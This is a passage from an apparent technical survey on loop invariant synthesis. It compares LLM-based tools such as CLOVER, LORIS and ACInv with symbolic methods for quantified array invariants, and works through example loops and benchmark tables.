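Z3 returned the counterexample x = 3, w = 3, y = 4, z = 3. This state satisfies the formula for x < z, which also allows x = z. The next iteration leads to x = 4 and w = 1, which satisfies none of the three formulas, so preservation fails. The iteration takes the path for x ≥ z, whose formula wrongly gives w = 0 when x = 3. CLOVER therefore kept the other two formulas. After four rounds, the model had changed the faulty one to

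y > z, x ≥ z, w = 3z − 2x and x ≤ y + z + 1.

The three formulas joined by "or" are inductive and prove the assertion that w ≤ 0 whenever x > y + z. When z is zero or negative, w starts at 0 and only falls, so the formula "x ≥ z and w ≤ 0" covers those runs from the start, and the model didn't have to find the equation w = −2x for them.

The invariant that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for this loop needs y > z in its first case and x ≥ 0 in its case for z ≤ 0, in addition to the change from w ≥ 0 to w = x. Without x ≥ 0, the invariant allows the state x = −50, y = −99, z = −100, w = 100, which violates the assertion.

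When preservation fails, the states before and after the iteration may belong to different paths, so CLOVER has to choose which path's formula to repair. It prompts the model to trace the program and judge whether it can reach the earlier state. If it can, CLOVER repairs the formula for the later state; otherwise, it repairs the formula for the earlier one. For x = 2, w = 2, y = 4, z = 3, tracing two iterations is enough to decide. If the model judges wrongly, CLOVER repairs the wrong path's formula, which can use up the time limit.

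*BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026) describes an earlier design by three members of the same team. This design also has the model work on one path at a time, but then gives it all the verified results and asks for an invariant of the whole program. The paper reports better accuracy than existing model-based tools in preliminary experiments but gives no scores, and the process was not yet fully automatic.

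### Several candidates matter more than targeted repair

Wang and colleagues removed parts of CLOVER to see how much each contributes on the 54 programs:

| Version | Solved | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOVER | 35 | 167 s | $0.23 |
| Rewrites the whole invariant after a failure | 27 | 134 s | $0.20 |
| Keeps one candidate per path | 20 | 104 s | $0.10 |

When the model rewrites the whole invariant, it often breaks formulas that were already correct. The version with one candidate per path still repairs formulas separately, but it has no other candidate to try when an early choice was bad.

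With one candidate per path, CLOVER solves no more programs than Clause2Inv and fewer than LaM4Inv, although both treat the loop as a whole. Dividing the task by path therefore does not by itself explain CLOVER's lead. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of keeping alternatives, because the one-candidate version costs less, which suggests that it makes fewer model calls. A fairer test, which Wang and colleagues did not include, would spend the same amount on several candidates for the whole loop.

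### Many branches do not make a loop hard

They also pooled the 420 programs from their linear, nonlinear and multiphase suites and grouped them by the number of paths through the loop body. A loop without an "if" has one path.

| Paths | Programs | Solved by CLOVER | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 174 | 98.9% | 19.3 s |
| 2 | 139 | 119 | 85.6% | 47.7 s |
| 3 | 33 | 31 | 93.9% | 50.4 s |
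| 4 | 55 | 50 | 90.9% | 70.2 s |
| 5 or more | 17 | 16 | 94.1% | 117.9 s |

CLOVER's success rate falls by 13 percentage points from loops with one path to loops with two, but it does not fall steadily after that. Two-path loops account for 20 of the 30 programs that CLOVER failed to solve. The time rises steadily with the number of paths because each path requires its own set of formulas.

Most loops with several paths come from the linear and nonlinear suites. If all 54 multiphase programs have at least two paths, the other suites contain 190 such loops. CLOVER solved 181 of these, or 95%, compared with 65% of the multiphase programs. An "if" in the loop body therefore doesn't make a loop hard by itself. Many loops with branches have an invariant that every path preserves, such as p + xy = ab in the multiplication program. The hard loops are those in which a different relation holds in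 each phase.

The group with the most paths has only 17 programs, so the table gives little evidence about loops with many branches, where CLOVER would have to request formulas for an exponentially growing number of paths.

### Right boundaries, wrong numbers

The loop for which GPT-5.1 wrote y = 4x − 16000 has four phases, and the model made mistakes in three of them. Both x and y start at 0. Each iteration adds 1 to x and changes y by an amount that depends on x. The program asserts that y = 0 when x = 10000.

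| Range of x | Change in y | The model's first equation | Correct equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4000 | +1 | y = x | y = x |
| 4000 to 4999 | +4 | y = 4x − 16000 | y = 4x − 12000 |
| 5000 to 5999 | −4 | y = −3x + 25000 | y = −4x + 28000 |
| 6000 and above | −1 | y = −x | y = −x + 10000 |

The model got all the boundaries right, but it only had to copy them from the program's "if" conditions. It got the rate of change wrong in one phase and the constant wrong in three.

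The constants are harder because they depend on earlier phases. The model's equation, y = 4x − 16000, can be written as y = 4(x − 4000), which counts only what y has gained since x = 4000. It leaves out the 4,000 that y had already reached. Requests that focus on a single path may encourage this mistake, because the starting value comes from a different path.

The counterexample could also have led to a wrong repair. Z3 returned x = 5000 and y = 4000, but in the program y = 8000 when x = 5000. The wrong value came from the faulty equation for the previous phase, which gives y = 3996 when x = 4999. CLOVER assigned the failure to the phase that starts at x = 5000. The equation for that phase was wrong too, but changing it to fit y = 4000 would only have replaced one wrong equation with another. CLOVER reached the correct equations after several rounds, but it could not solve this program without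 targeted repair.

A tool could calculate these constants, as it could the coefficients in the cube program. In the phase from 5,000 to 5,999, y changes by −4 in each iteration, so y = −4x + c. The phase starts at x = 5000 and y = 8000, which gives c = 28000. ImplCheck similarly fits an equation to a few states near the start of a phase, whereas CLOVER has the model do the arithmetic.

### Cases without the right condition

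A model can also find the right relation for each case but leave out the condition that separates them. This happened in the program from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* for which the model retreated to a statement about remainders modulo 4. If a flag is set, k stays at 0. Otherwise, j and k keep a linear relationship. The following loop behaves in this way:

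```
// before the loop: j = 2, k = 0, flag has any value
while (unknown()) {
    if (flag) { j = j + 4; }
    else      { j = j + 2;  k = k + 1; }
}
// to prove: if k ≠ 0, then j = 2k + 2
```

The model's guess was "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0". This is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. It allows the state j = 4, k = 1 with the flag set, from which an iteration leads to j = 8, k = 1, where both halves are false. The program never reaches the earlier state, because k cannot change while the flag is set, but the guess does not mention the flag. An inductive version does:

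(flag is not set and j = 2k + 2) or (flag is set and k = 0).

When LORIS reported that preservation had failed, the model either deleted the invariant or replaced it with the weaker statement that j − 2k − 2 is divisible by 4. Both branches of the loop above preserve this statement, since one adds 4 to j − 2k and the other leaves it unchanged. But the statement also allows j = 8 and k = 1, which violates the assertion.

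The missing condition was in the program's "if" statement. ImplCheck takes its phase guards from such tests, and CLOVER would request a separate formula for each of the two branches, so this error looks easier to avoid if a tool divides the loop by branch. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of LORIS, using the loop with w. LORIS's feedback can show that w = x fails once x ≥ z, but it does not suggest splitting the invariant there.

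The program with an unreachable branch, which LORIS also failed to solve, shows the opposite mistake. There the model added cases for a negative y that never occurs. The correct invariant needs no "or" at all:

x ≤ y ≤ 100x and z = 10w.

All four variables start at 0. One branch adds 1 to x and 100 to y, another adds 1 to both if x ≥ 4, and every iteration adds 1 to w and 10 to z. All these changes preserve the invariant, which also rules out the branch that would make y negative. The program's assertion that x < 4 or y > 2 follows because y ≥ x. Splitting the loop by path might not help, since the model might still propose cases for the path that never runs.

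### Loops that repeat their phases

Wang and colleagues report that many of the multiphase programs CLOVER failed to solve have a modulo operation, which computes a remainder, in a branch condition. Such loops return to earlier phases again and again. They discuss one periodic loop in detail, in which the modulo operation is in an assignment:

```
// before the loop: x = 0, y = 0, z = 0
while (unknown()) {
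    if (x < 500) { z = z + 2; }
    x = (x + 1) % 1000;
    y = y + 1;
}
// to prove: if x = 0, then y = z
```

The variable y counts iterations, and x goes from 0 to 999 and then starts again. In the first half of each cycle, z grows twice as fast as y and gets 500 ahead. In the second half, z stays the same and y catches up.

According to Wang and colleagues, finding an invariant for this loop is still an open problem for all the tools they tested. Yet the invariant is short:

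A loop with two phases can have a disjunctive invariant, such as `(0 ≤ x ≤ 500 and z = y + x) or (501 ≤ x ≤ 999 and z = y + 1000 − x)`.

It holds on entry, when all three variables are 0. There are four kinds of iteration to check for preservation:

- If x ≤ 499, z rises by 2 while x and y each rise by 1, so z = y + x still holds.
- If x = 500, then z = y + 500. After the iteration, x = 501 and y is one larger, so z = y + 499, as the second case requires.
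- If 501 ≤ x ≤ 998, x and y each rise by 1, so y − x and z stay the same.
- If x = 999, then z = y + 1. After the iteration, x = 0 and y is one larger, so z = y, as the first case requires.

When x = 0, only the first case applies, and it gives z = y.

The invariant that Wang and colleagues print includes the bound y < 1000 in its second case. This bound fails in the second cycle. After 1,501 iterations, x = 501, y = 1501 and z = 2000, which satisfies neither case. Wang and colleagues probably meant x < 1000, which would make the invariant correct.

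They attribute the difficulty to the need to reason about how often each branch runs. The invariant does not require counting cycles, because the difference between z and y depends only on the position within the cycle. But this is not obvious from the early states of a run. Throughout the first cycle y equals x, and in its first half z also equals 2x. Both equations are simpler than z = y + x but false later on, so a tool that fits equations to states would need a state from the second cycle, such as x = 1, y = 1001, z = 1002, to rule them out.

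CLOVER's method of judging counterexamples is also poorly suited to this loop. Wang and colleagues expect the model to trace the program successfully because most counterexamples have small values that the program reaches within a few iterations. If the model guesses y = x, the counterexample is the step from x = 999, y = 999 to x = 0, y = 1000. The model would have to trace 999 iterations to confirm that the program reaches the first of these states.

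## Deriving statements about every array element

One of the simplest loops that needs a quantified array invariant sets every element of an array to zero:

```
// before the loop: n ≥ 0, i = 0
while (i < n) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
// to prove: a[k] = 0 for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ n - 1
```

The invariant is that a[k] = 0 for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1. On entry, i = 0, so the range is empty and the invariant holds. Each iteration writes 0 to a[i] and extends the range to include that cell. At exit, i ≥ n, so the range covers the whole array.

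In *An encoding of array verification problems into array-free Horn clauses*, Monniaux and Gonnord (2015) tried almost the same loop, which writes 42 instead of 0, on Eldarica, Spacer and the PDR engine of Z3, three solvers for constrained Horn clauses. None proved the assertion. Many methods can find the bounds 0 ≤ i ≤ n, but Monniaux and Gonnord suspect that these solvers could not infer statements about all elements of an array. No algorithm can even check every such statement, because "for all" combined with arithmetic and an array can describe the run of any program.

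### The cells that the loop has not reached

The next loop adds 1 to each element in place. The array b holds a copy of the original values and never changes:

```
// before the loop: n ≥ 0, i = 0, a[k] = b[k] for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ n - 1
while (i < n) {
    a[i] = a[i] + 1;
    i = i + 1;
}
// to prove: a[k] = b[k] + 1 for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ n - 1
```

The analogy with the zeroing loop suggests the candidate invariant a[k] = b[k] + 1 for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1. This candidate is true whenever execution reaches the loop head, and it implies the assertion at exit, but the loop body does not preserve it from every state that satisfies it. For example, the state i = 0, n = 1, a[0] = 7, b[0] = 3 satisfies it because the range of k is empty, but after one iteration a[0] is 8 and b[0] + 1 is 4.

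The proof needs a second clause for the remaining cells, which still hold their old values: a[k] = b[k] for every k with i ≤ k ≤ n − 1. This clause is inductive by itself, because an iteration changes only a[i], and that cell then leaves the range. It also implies that a[i] = b[i] just before the write, so the new value is b[i] + 1, as the clause about processed cells requires.

The zeroing loop does not need a clause about unchanged cells because the value it writes does not depend on the cell's previous value. In the increment loop, Houdini would delete a correct guess about the processed cells if that clause were missing, just as it deletes x = n³ when the equation for y is missing.

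### One summary for each segment

Gopan, Reps and Sagiv proposed in 2005 dividing an array into segments, such as the cells before i, the cell a[i] and the cells after i, and keeping one summary for each. They give a[i] its own segment so that the analysis can replace its summary when the program writes to it. When the program writes to one cell of a longer segment, the analysis can only add the new value to the segment's possible values, because the other cells keep their contents.

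Cousot, Cousot and Logozzo's 2011 version finds the boundaries during the analysis and allows segments to be empty. On the zeroing loop, it works roughly like this:

1. On entry, there is one segment, from 0 to n − 1, with unknown contents.
2. The first iteration writes 0 to a[0]. This splits the segment into cell 0, which contains 0, and the cells from 1 onwards, which are still unknown. Since i is now 1, the boundary is at i.
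3. The analysis merges this result with the state on entry, where i = 0 and the left-hand segment is empty. The merged description has zeros from 0 to i − 1 and unknown contents from i to n − 1.
4. Another iteration splits off a[i] and sets it to 0. The two neighbouring segments of zeros merge, which gives the same description as before, so the analysis stops.

For the increment loop, summarizing a's values alone is not enough, because the invariant relates a to b. Halbwachs and Péron (2008) allow a summary to relate several arrays at the same index. The left segment's summary is then a[k] = b[k] + 1, and the right segment's is a[k] = b[k]. The clause about unchanged cells requires no extra search, because every segment has a summary, including the one the loop has not reached.

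*Array-Carrying Symbolic Execution for Function Contract Generation* (Lu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses segments to describe whole functions. Its tool generates a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the memory the function may change. One example, from the cryptographic library openHiTLS, has two loops. The first handles four elements per iteration, so k iterations change cells 0 to 4k − 1. The second handles the rest, from 4k to n − 1. The tool merges the two ranges and reports that the function may change cells 0 to n − 1.

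Lu and colleagues tested the tool on 281 programs, not all of which use arrays. Frama-C proved everything the tool had generated for 68 of them, compared with 10 for AutoDeduct, an existing tool. But 53 of the 68 come from a suite of small single-loop programs, and neither tool fully succeeded on any of the 31 openHiTLS functions. Passing the test is also little evidence that the results are strong, because there is no assertion to prove and a weak postcondition can pass.

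The tool also gets its loop invariants from separate generators. It can split a segment only if the segment's offset and length are constants, so it could not carry out step 4 above, where the boundary is the variable i.

### Finding the range and the property

Srivastava and Gulwani (2009) use templates such as "for all k, if … then …", with blanks for the range of indices and the property. The user supplies the template and a list of predicates, and the tool fills each blank with some of the predicates joined by "and".

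For the zeroing loop, suppose the list contains 0 ≤ k, k < i, k ≤ i, k < n and a[k] = 0. If the tool puts a[k] = 0 in the second gap, it still has to find the range:

| Range | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ k | fails on entry, where the array may contain anything |
| 0 ≤ k and k ≤ i | fails on entry, because a[0] may not be 0 |
| 0 ≤ k and k < i | inductive, and proves the assertion |

Adding a predicate to the first gap weakens the statement, and adding one to the second strengthens it, so the tool can adjust a failed candidate in the right direction without trying every combination. The increment loop needs a template with two quantified statements and a list that contains both a[k] = b[k] + 1 and a[k] = b[k]. If the user leaves out either predicate, the tool cannot find the invariant.

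*SMT-Based Array Invariant Generation* extends the approach based on Farkas' lemma to programs with arrays. This became more practical once solvers got better at handling products of unknowns.

Gulwani, McCloskey and Tiwari (2008) obtain the range by merging states, as other abstract domains do. In the zeroing loop, no cells are known to be zero when i = 0, cell 0 is known to be zero when i = 1, and cells 0 and 1 are known to be zero when i = 2. The analysis has to find one condition on k and i that fits all these cases, which is 0 ≤ k < i.

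The usual merging operations cannot do this safely because they may return too large a set. That is harmless for a set of reachable states, where a larger set only makes the invariant weaker. But enlarging a range of indices adds the claim that more cells are 0, which may be false. The analysis therefore needs operations that return a smaller range when they cannot return the exact one. Gulwani et al. showed how to build these automatically from the operations of existing domains.

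The range is often visible in the program's text. *Quantified Invariants via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Fedyukovich, Prabhu and colleagues, 2019) extends the tool FreqHorn to arrays. FreqHorn first determines which elements each loop accesses, then looks for facts about individual elements and tests whether they hold throughout that range. In the zeroing loop, i starts at 0 and goes up by 1, so the loop has accessed elements 0 to i − 1, and the assignment a[i] = 0 suggests the property a[k] = 0. The increment loop also needs a candidate about elements it has not accessed yet.

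This kind of specialisation matters. Polgreen and Seshia (2020) say in *SynRG* that the best general solvers for syntax-guided synthesis fail on arrays of unbounded size, because both the specification and the solution may need quantifiers.

### Following one cell

Monniaux and Gonnord avoid quantifiers by replacing the whole array with a single cell. They choose an index k, which can be any index but stays the same throughout the run, and keep only the value v of a[k]. The zeroing loop then becomes a problem about four numbers, n, i, k and v:

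- On entry, i = 0, k is any index from 0 to n − 1, and v is any number.
- If k ≠ i, an iteration leaves v alone and adds 1 to i.
- If k = i, an iteration sets v to 0 and adds 1 to i.

A solver that does not support arrays can find the invariant "k ≥ i or v = 0", which needs an "or" but no "for all". When the loop exits, i ≥ n and k < n, so k < i and therefore v = 0. Because k could be any index, this proves that every cell is 0.

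The increment loop works in the same way if the encoding also follows w, the value of b[k]. The invariant is then

(k < i and v = w + 1) or (k ≥ i and v = w).

The clauses about processed and unchanged cells have become the two cases of a disjunctive invariant.

Tracking only one cell loses information about how cells relate. Suppose a program fills an array either with zeros or with ones, and the choice affects no other variable. In some runs a[0] = 0 and in others a[1] = 1, but never both in the same run. With a single cell, the encoding cannot rule out an array containing both values, so it cannot prove that all elements are equal. Tracking a second cell solves this problem but adds two variables.

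Mann, Irfan and colleagues get a similar effect in *Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (2022) by adding auxiliary variables to the program. A prophecy variable holds a value that matters only later, such as the index p that the assertion will check. For the zeroing loop, the invariant "if 0 ≤ p < i, then a[p] = 0" is inductive and has no quantifier. The tool adds such variables automatically when a failed proof shows they are needed.

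The evaluation in the 2021 version of the paper includes two solvers that cannot produce quantified invariants, ic3ia and Spacer in its default configuration. Neither solved any of the programs from the test suite of Quic3, a solver made for quantified invariants.

### Adding quantifiers on demand

*Quantifiers on Demand* (Gurfinkel, Shoham and Vizel, 2021) presents Quic3, which extends IC3, the algorithm that Bradley's loops illustrate. IC3 looks for a state from which the program could later violate the assertion, and learns a clause that excludes this state and others like it.

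In the increment loop, one such state is i = 0, n = 1, a[0] = 7, b[0] = 3. The clause "if i = 0 and n ≥ 1, then a[0] = b[0]" excludes it, but the search would then need a clause for a[1], another for a[2], and so on without end. Quantified generalisation replaces the fixed index with a variable and adds "for all". Here it could produce the clause "a[k] = b[k] for every k with i ≤ k ≤ n − 1". The failure of the clause about processed cells can thus lead the search to the clause it depends on.

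To check whether the clauses it has learned already form an invariant, Quic3 also substitutes particular indices into them and has the solver test the resulting statements. The algorithm may run forever, but Gurfinkel and colleagues guarantee that it keeps examining longer and longer executions.

Many other verifiers use interpolants to generalise from failed runs. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part of a run, contradicts the rest, and mentions only what the two parts share. Monniaux and Gonnord point out that this is hard for arrays, because a tool needs an interpolant that generalises to an invariant. *Towards Quantifier-Free Interpolation in Array Languages with Unbounded Data Specifications* (2026) adds new functions to several array logics so that interpolants need no quantifiers, and names invariant inference as an application.

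### Working out what each iteration writes

Kovács and Voronkov (2009) describe the loop's writes as logical facts and use a theorem prover to derive conclusions from them. For the increment loop, the facts include that iteration p writes to cell p (counting from 0), and that a cell keeps its original value until some iteration writes to it. It follows that iteration p reads the original value of a[p] and replaces it with that value plus 1. The method keeps only conclusions that do not contain the extra symbols introduced for iterations and writes. These conclusions can combine "for all" with "there exists". The prover derives them without using a particular assertion as a goal, so many may be useless for the proof at hand.

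Frohn and Giesl (2026), in *Accelerating Loops with Arrays*, compute a formula for the whole array after m iterations, much as recurrence solving does for numbers. For the increment loop, the cell with index c then contains

a[c] + 1 if i ≤ c < i + m, and a[c] otherwise,

where a and i stand for the values before the m iterations. The "otherwise" part covers the unchanged cells, so this one formula gives both clauses.

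Earlier methods of this kind could exactly handle only loops that write to each cell at most once. Frohn and Giesl's method can also handle some loops that read a value written in the previous iteration. Their main example swaps a[i] with a[i + 1] and then adds 1 to i, which writes to most cells twice. After m iterations, the value that started in a[i] is in a[i + m], and each of the values it passed has moved one cell to the left.

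Frohn and Giesl implemented the method in a tool called LoAT and tested it on 201 of the 439 array programs in SV-COMP, with a limit of 60 seconds per program. The other programs use C features that their translator does not support. Most of the 201 assertions are true, and LoAT's algorithm is mainly for finding violations, so they made a second set with the assertions negated.

| Solver | Original: violations found | Original: proofs | Negated: violations found | Negated: proofs |
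|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoAT | 24 | 1 | 120 | 9 |
| LoAT without array formulas | 2 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Eldarica | 0 | 2 | 68 | 10 |
| Z3 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 0 |
| Golem | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The array formulas nearly doubled the number of violations that LoAT found on the negated set, but no solver proved more than two of the original programs correct. That number is low partly because Frohn and Giesl chose the configuration of each solver that was best at finding violations. The results therefore do not show how many array invariants these solvers can find when configured to prove programs correct.

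### Induction on the length of the array

*Diffy* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Unadkat, 2021) often avoids quantified loop invariants. The tool proves an assertion for arrays of length N by assuming it for length N − 1. For the zeroing loop, it moves the last iteration to after the loop. The shortened loop is assumed to set the first N − 1 cells to 0, and the moved iteration sets the last one.

In the increment loop, the removed iteration is a[N − 1] = a[N − 1] + 1. The proof requires that a[N − 1] still has its original value before this iteration runs. Diffy gets this from the precondition, after checking that the shortened loop does not change the cell. A fact about one cell therefore replaces the clause about all unchanged cells.

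The method is harder to apply when the length also appears in the calculations, as in this simplified version of one of their examples:

```
x = 0;
for (i = 0; i < N; i++) { x = x + N*N; }
for (j = 0; j < N; j++) { b[j] = x + j; }
// to prove: b[j] = j + N³ for every j with 0 ≤ j ≤ N - 1
```

Shortening both loops by one iteration does not give the program for length N − 1, because that program adds (N − 1)² in each iteration instead of N². Diffy therefore compares the two versions:

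1. After i iterations of the upper loop, the values of x differ by i(2N − 1), because N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1. After all N − 1 iterations, they differ by (N − 1)(2N − 1).
2. The lower loop needs the final value of x, but the shortened upper loop is missing its last addition. Diffy puts this N² into the lower loop, so the values of b[j] differ by (N − 1)(2N − 1) + N², which is N³ − (N − 1)³.
3. By assumption, the program for length N − 1 gives b[j] = j + (N − 1)³. Adding the difference gives j + N³ for the first N − 1 cells.
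4. The two removed iterations calculate the final x and the last cell. To prove that this cell is correct too, Diffy adds x = N³ to the claim and repeats the induction.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the relations in the first two steps difference invariants. In their experiments, these relations never needed more than quadratic expressions in N.

The benefit is larger for nested loops. Another of their examples starts with an array of zeros and a variable S equal to N:

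```
for (k = 0; k < N; k++) {
    for (l = 0; l < N; l++) { A[l] = A[l] + 1; }
    A[k] = A[k] + S;
}
// to prove: A[j] = 2N for every j with 0 ≤ j ≤ N - 1
```

A conventional proof needs an invariant for each loop. The outer loop's invariant is that A[j] = k + N if j < k, and A[j] = k otherwise. The inner loop's invariant is that A[j] equals k, plus 1 if j < l, plus N if j < k. The inner invariant divides the array into three ranges, whose order depends on whether l is smaller than k. Diffy proves the assertion within a few seconds without either invariant.

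Chakraborty and colleagues compared Diffy with three other tools on 303 programs, with a 60-second time limit. The table shows how many of the 157 correct programs each tool verified. Vajra is an earlier tool that also uses induction on the array length. VeriAbs won the array category of SV-COMP in 2020 and 2021, and VIAP won it in 2019.

| Correct programs | Total | Diffy | Vajra | VeriAbs | VIAP |
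|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard array operations | 110 | 110 | 110 | 96 | 16 |
| Branches that depend on N, or remainders | 24 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Nested loops | 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 157 | 151 | 110 | 110 | 20 |

The suite favours Diffy because it consists of Vajra's own test programs and harder ones that Chakraborty and colleagues added to test their approach. VeriAbs verified five of the six programs that Diffy missed, so the two tools together would have verified 156. With a time limit of 100 seconds instead of 60, VIAP verified 89 more programs, while the other tools' results stayed the same.

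### Sorting, sums and stored indices

A sorted array satisfies a[k] ≤ a[l] whenever k < l. This property compares two cells of the same array, so an encoding that follows a single cell cannot express it. Monniaux and Gonnord's encoding follows two cells, and Spacer used it to prove automatically that selection sort returns a sorted array. Halbwachs and Péron's segment analysis can show the same for insertion sort.

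A sorting program should guarantee that its output is sorted and that it is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains each value the same number of times. Sortedness alone is not enough, because the zeroing loop also leaves a sorted array. Srivastava and Gulwani use templates with "for all" and "there exists" to state that every original value still occurs. This is weaker than being a permutation if values can repeat. For example, changing [1, 1, 2] to [1, 2, 2] keeps every original value, but the result is not a permutation of the input.

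Monniaux and Gonnord add a table that records how often each value occurs in the array. When a program swaps a[i] and a[j], the first write removes one copy of the old a[i] from the table and adds a copy of a[j]. The second write reverses this change, which restores the original counts. With this table, they proved automatically that selection sort returns a permutation of its input.

Sums cause a different problem. If a loop adds each a[i] to a variable s, its invariant is that s equals the sum of the cells from 0 to i − 1. No statement about each cell separately can express this, and tracking two or three cells doesn't help. Frohn and Giesl have the same problem with a loop that sets a[i + 1] to a[i] + a[i + 1]. After m iterations, a[i + m] contains the sum of m + 1 original cells, but their formulas have no symbol for a sum of variable length. They leave such loops to future work. Lu and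 colleagues treat the sum or maximum of a segment as a single quantity they can use in further calculations, but they rely on a separate generator to recognise the loop that computes it.

The methods also depend on knowing which cells a loop has processed. If the zeroing loop wrote to a[p[i]] instead of a[i], where p is another array, the zeros could be anywhere. The invariant would be that a[p[j]] = 0 for every j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i − 1, which segments with boundaries at 0, i and n cannot describe. Frohn and Giesl require the index of each write to move in only one direction, but p[i] may jump back and forth. Diffy may also fail on such programs if it cannot work out how a removed iteration affects the loops that follow.

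For the increment loop, the same change can make the invariant false as well as changing its form. If p contains the same index twice, the loop adds 1 to that cell twice, and a[p[j]] = b[p[j]] + 1 is false. The clause holds only if the entries of p that the loop uses are all different, which is itself a quantified statement about an array. Without that condition, the invariant has to include the number of times each index has occurred in p so far.

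## How models do on array loops

Most of the scores so far come from programs without arrays. Loopy's 469 programs have none, and according to Wei and colleagues, neither do the 316 linear and 50 nonlinear programs that several later tools were tested on. Studies that include array programs usually mix them with others and publish one score for the whole suite, so most of the evidence on array loops is indirect.

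### Array programs inside larger suites

Quokka's 866 programs from SV-COMP include some with arrays, but GPT-5.2's score of 710 verified invariants is for the whole set. The answer format also limits what the score shows about arrays, because the prompt requires a single condition in C, which has no "for all". For the loop that sets an array to zero, a model could write "i = 0 or a[i − 1] = 0", which is true but covers only one cell. If the array had a small fixed length, the model could list the cells one by one. For an array of arbitrary length, it can't write the invariant, and UAutomizer would have to find it without help. A failure on such a program therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't guess the invariant.

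JML, a specification language for Java, has a "for all" quantifier. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) used JML to test 14 models on 700 small Java programs. The models had to write each program's precondition, postcondition and loop invariants, and the verifier OpenJML checked the result. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 16.6%, with a prompt that divides the task into steps. On programs with loops, success rates stayed below 10%.

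These figures are a poor guide to how well models find array invariants, because Le-Cong and colleagues sort the programs by control flow, not by whether they use arrays, and because syntax errors were the most common failure. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

In the same study, Le-Cong and colleagues tested the models on programs rewritten without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables, which the evaluations on nonlinear loops did not do. Models failed on 27% (DeepSeek-V3) to 39% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the rewritten versions of programs they had succeeded on. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the sampling setting makes answers vary, so a model could also fail on a second attempt at the original program.

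Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, used newer models to annotate 355 C files in ACSL, Frama-C's annotation language, which also has a "for all". On average, Frama-C proved about 82% of the goals it generated from GPT-5.2's annotations and 94% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2's. But it proved 99% when the annotations came from its own RTE plugin, which only adds checks against run-time errors. Annotations that are easy to prove raise this percentage, so a file whose only annotation is i ≥ 0 can score 100% with no annotation about the array's contents.

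### AutoSpec and ACInv

AutoSpec, a tool from 2024, handles C programs with arrays, pointers, nested loops and function calls. A model writes the annotations, and a verifier filters them over several rounds. According to Beg and colleagues, it verified 79% of its benchmark programs, but most of the programs in its suites are numerical.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models*, compare AutoSpec with their own tool, ACInv, which works as follows:

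1. A parser lists the program's data structures, its loops and the variables that each loop changes.
2. The model writes predicates for each data structure, for example that a stack is valid or full.
3. The model proposes invariants for the innermost loop and then works outwards.
4. Separate sessions with the model judge each invariant. They strengthen it if they judge it correct and weaken or discard it if not, for up to five rounds.

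Step 4 of ACInv uses a model where other tools use a checker. The model can misjudge an invariant, so ACInv's output is not sound until a verifier has confirmed it.

The table shows how many programs could be verified with each tool's invariants, using counts calculated from the published rates. The paper mentions 227 programs with lists, trees and hash tables, but its rates fit a total of only 129. The prompt for "GPT-4o alone" was just a request for invariants, with no examples.

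| Programs | Total | GPT-4o alone | AutoSpec | ACInv with GPT-3.5 | ACInv with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, trees and hash tables | 129 | 7 | 2 | 18 | 41 |
| Other data structures, from SV-COMP | 26 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| FFmpeg, an audio and video library | 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Frama-C exercises with loops | 29 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Three mainly numerical suites | 200 | 52 | 168 | 125 | 157 |

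The SV-COMP and FFmpeg rows are probably the closest to array programs. ACInv with GPT-4o solved 18 of these 43 programs, AutoSpec solved 9, and GPT-4o alone solved 6. AutoSpec was slightly ahead of ACInv on the numerical suites. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute AutoSpec's low scores on data structures to the mainly numerical examples in its prompts.

A "data structure" in this comparison is a declared record type, called a struct in C. A loop over a plain array counts as a program without data structures, so the bottom two rows may contain array loops as well. The table shows that models do worse on programs that use record types, but it doesn't give a success rate for quantified array invariants.

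### What linked lists suggest about arrays

The top row of the table comes from LIG-MM, a suite of 312 programs. *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, collects them from coursework, earlier benchmarks and system software such as the Linux kernel. The programs' invariants describe the shape of a structure in memory, such as a chain of nodes, rather than a range of indices. The suite is still useful here because it lets us compare models with a symbolic tool on the same programs.

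One example reverses a linked list, in which each node's "tail" points to the next node:

```
// before the loop: w = NULL, v = p, and p points to a list
while (v != NULL) {
    t = v->tail;
    v->tail = w;
    w = v;
    v = t;
}
// to prove: w points to a well-formed list
```

After at least one iteration, w starts a chain that ends at p, and v starts a separate list of the nodes not yet reversed. The invariant resembles that of the increment loop, which has one clause for processed cells and another for unchanged ones. Before the first iteration, w is empty, so the full invariant also needs a disjunction.

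With one attempt per program, GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the suite. SLING, a tool that infers invariants from runs and uses no language model, solved 12.8%. With eight attempts, GPT-4 reached 18% and SLING 22%. The two scored almost the same on singly linked lists (34% and 33%), but SLING did better on doubly linked ones (25% against 14%). SLING might have done better under other conditions, because Liu, Wu and colleagues had to rebuild its software environment, and its makers had tested it mainly on programs that use function calls instead of loops.

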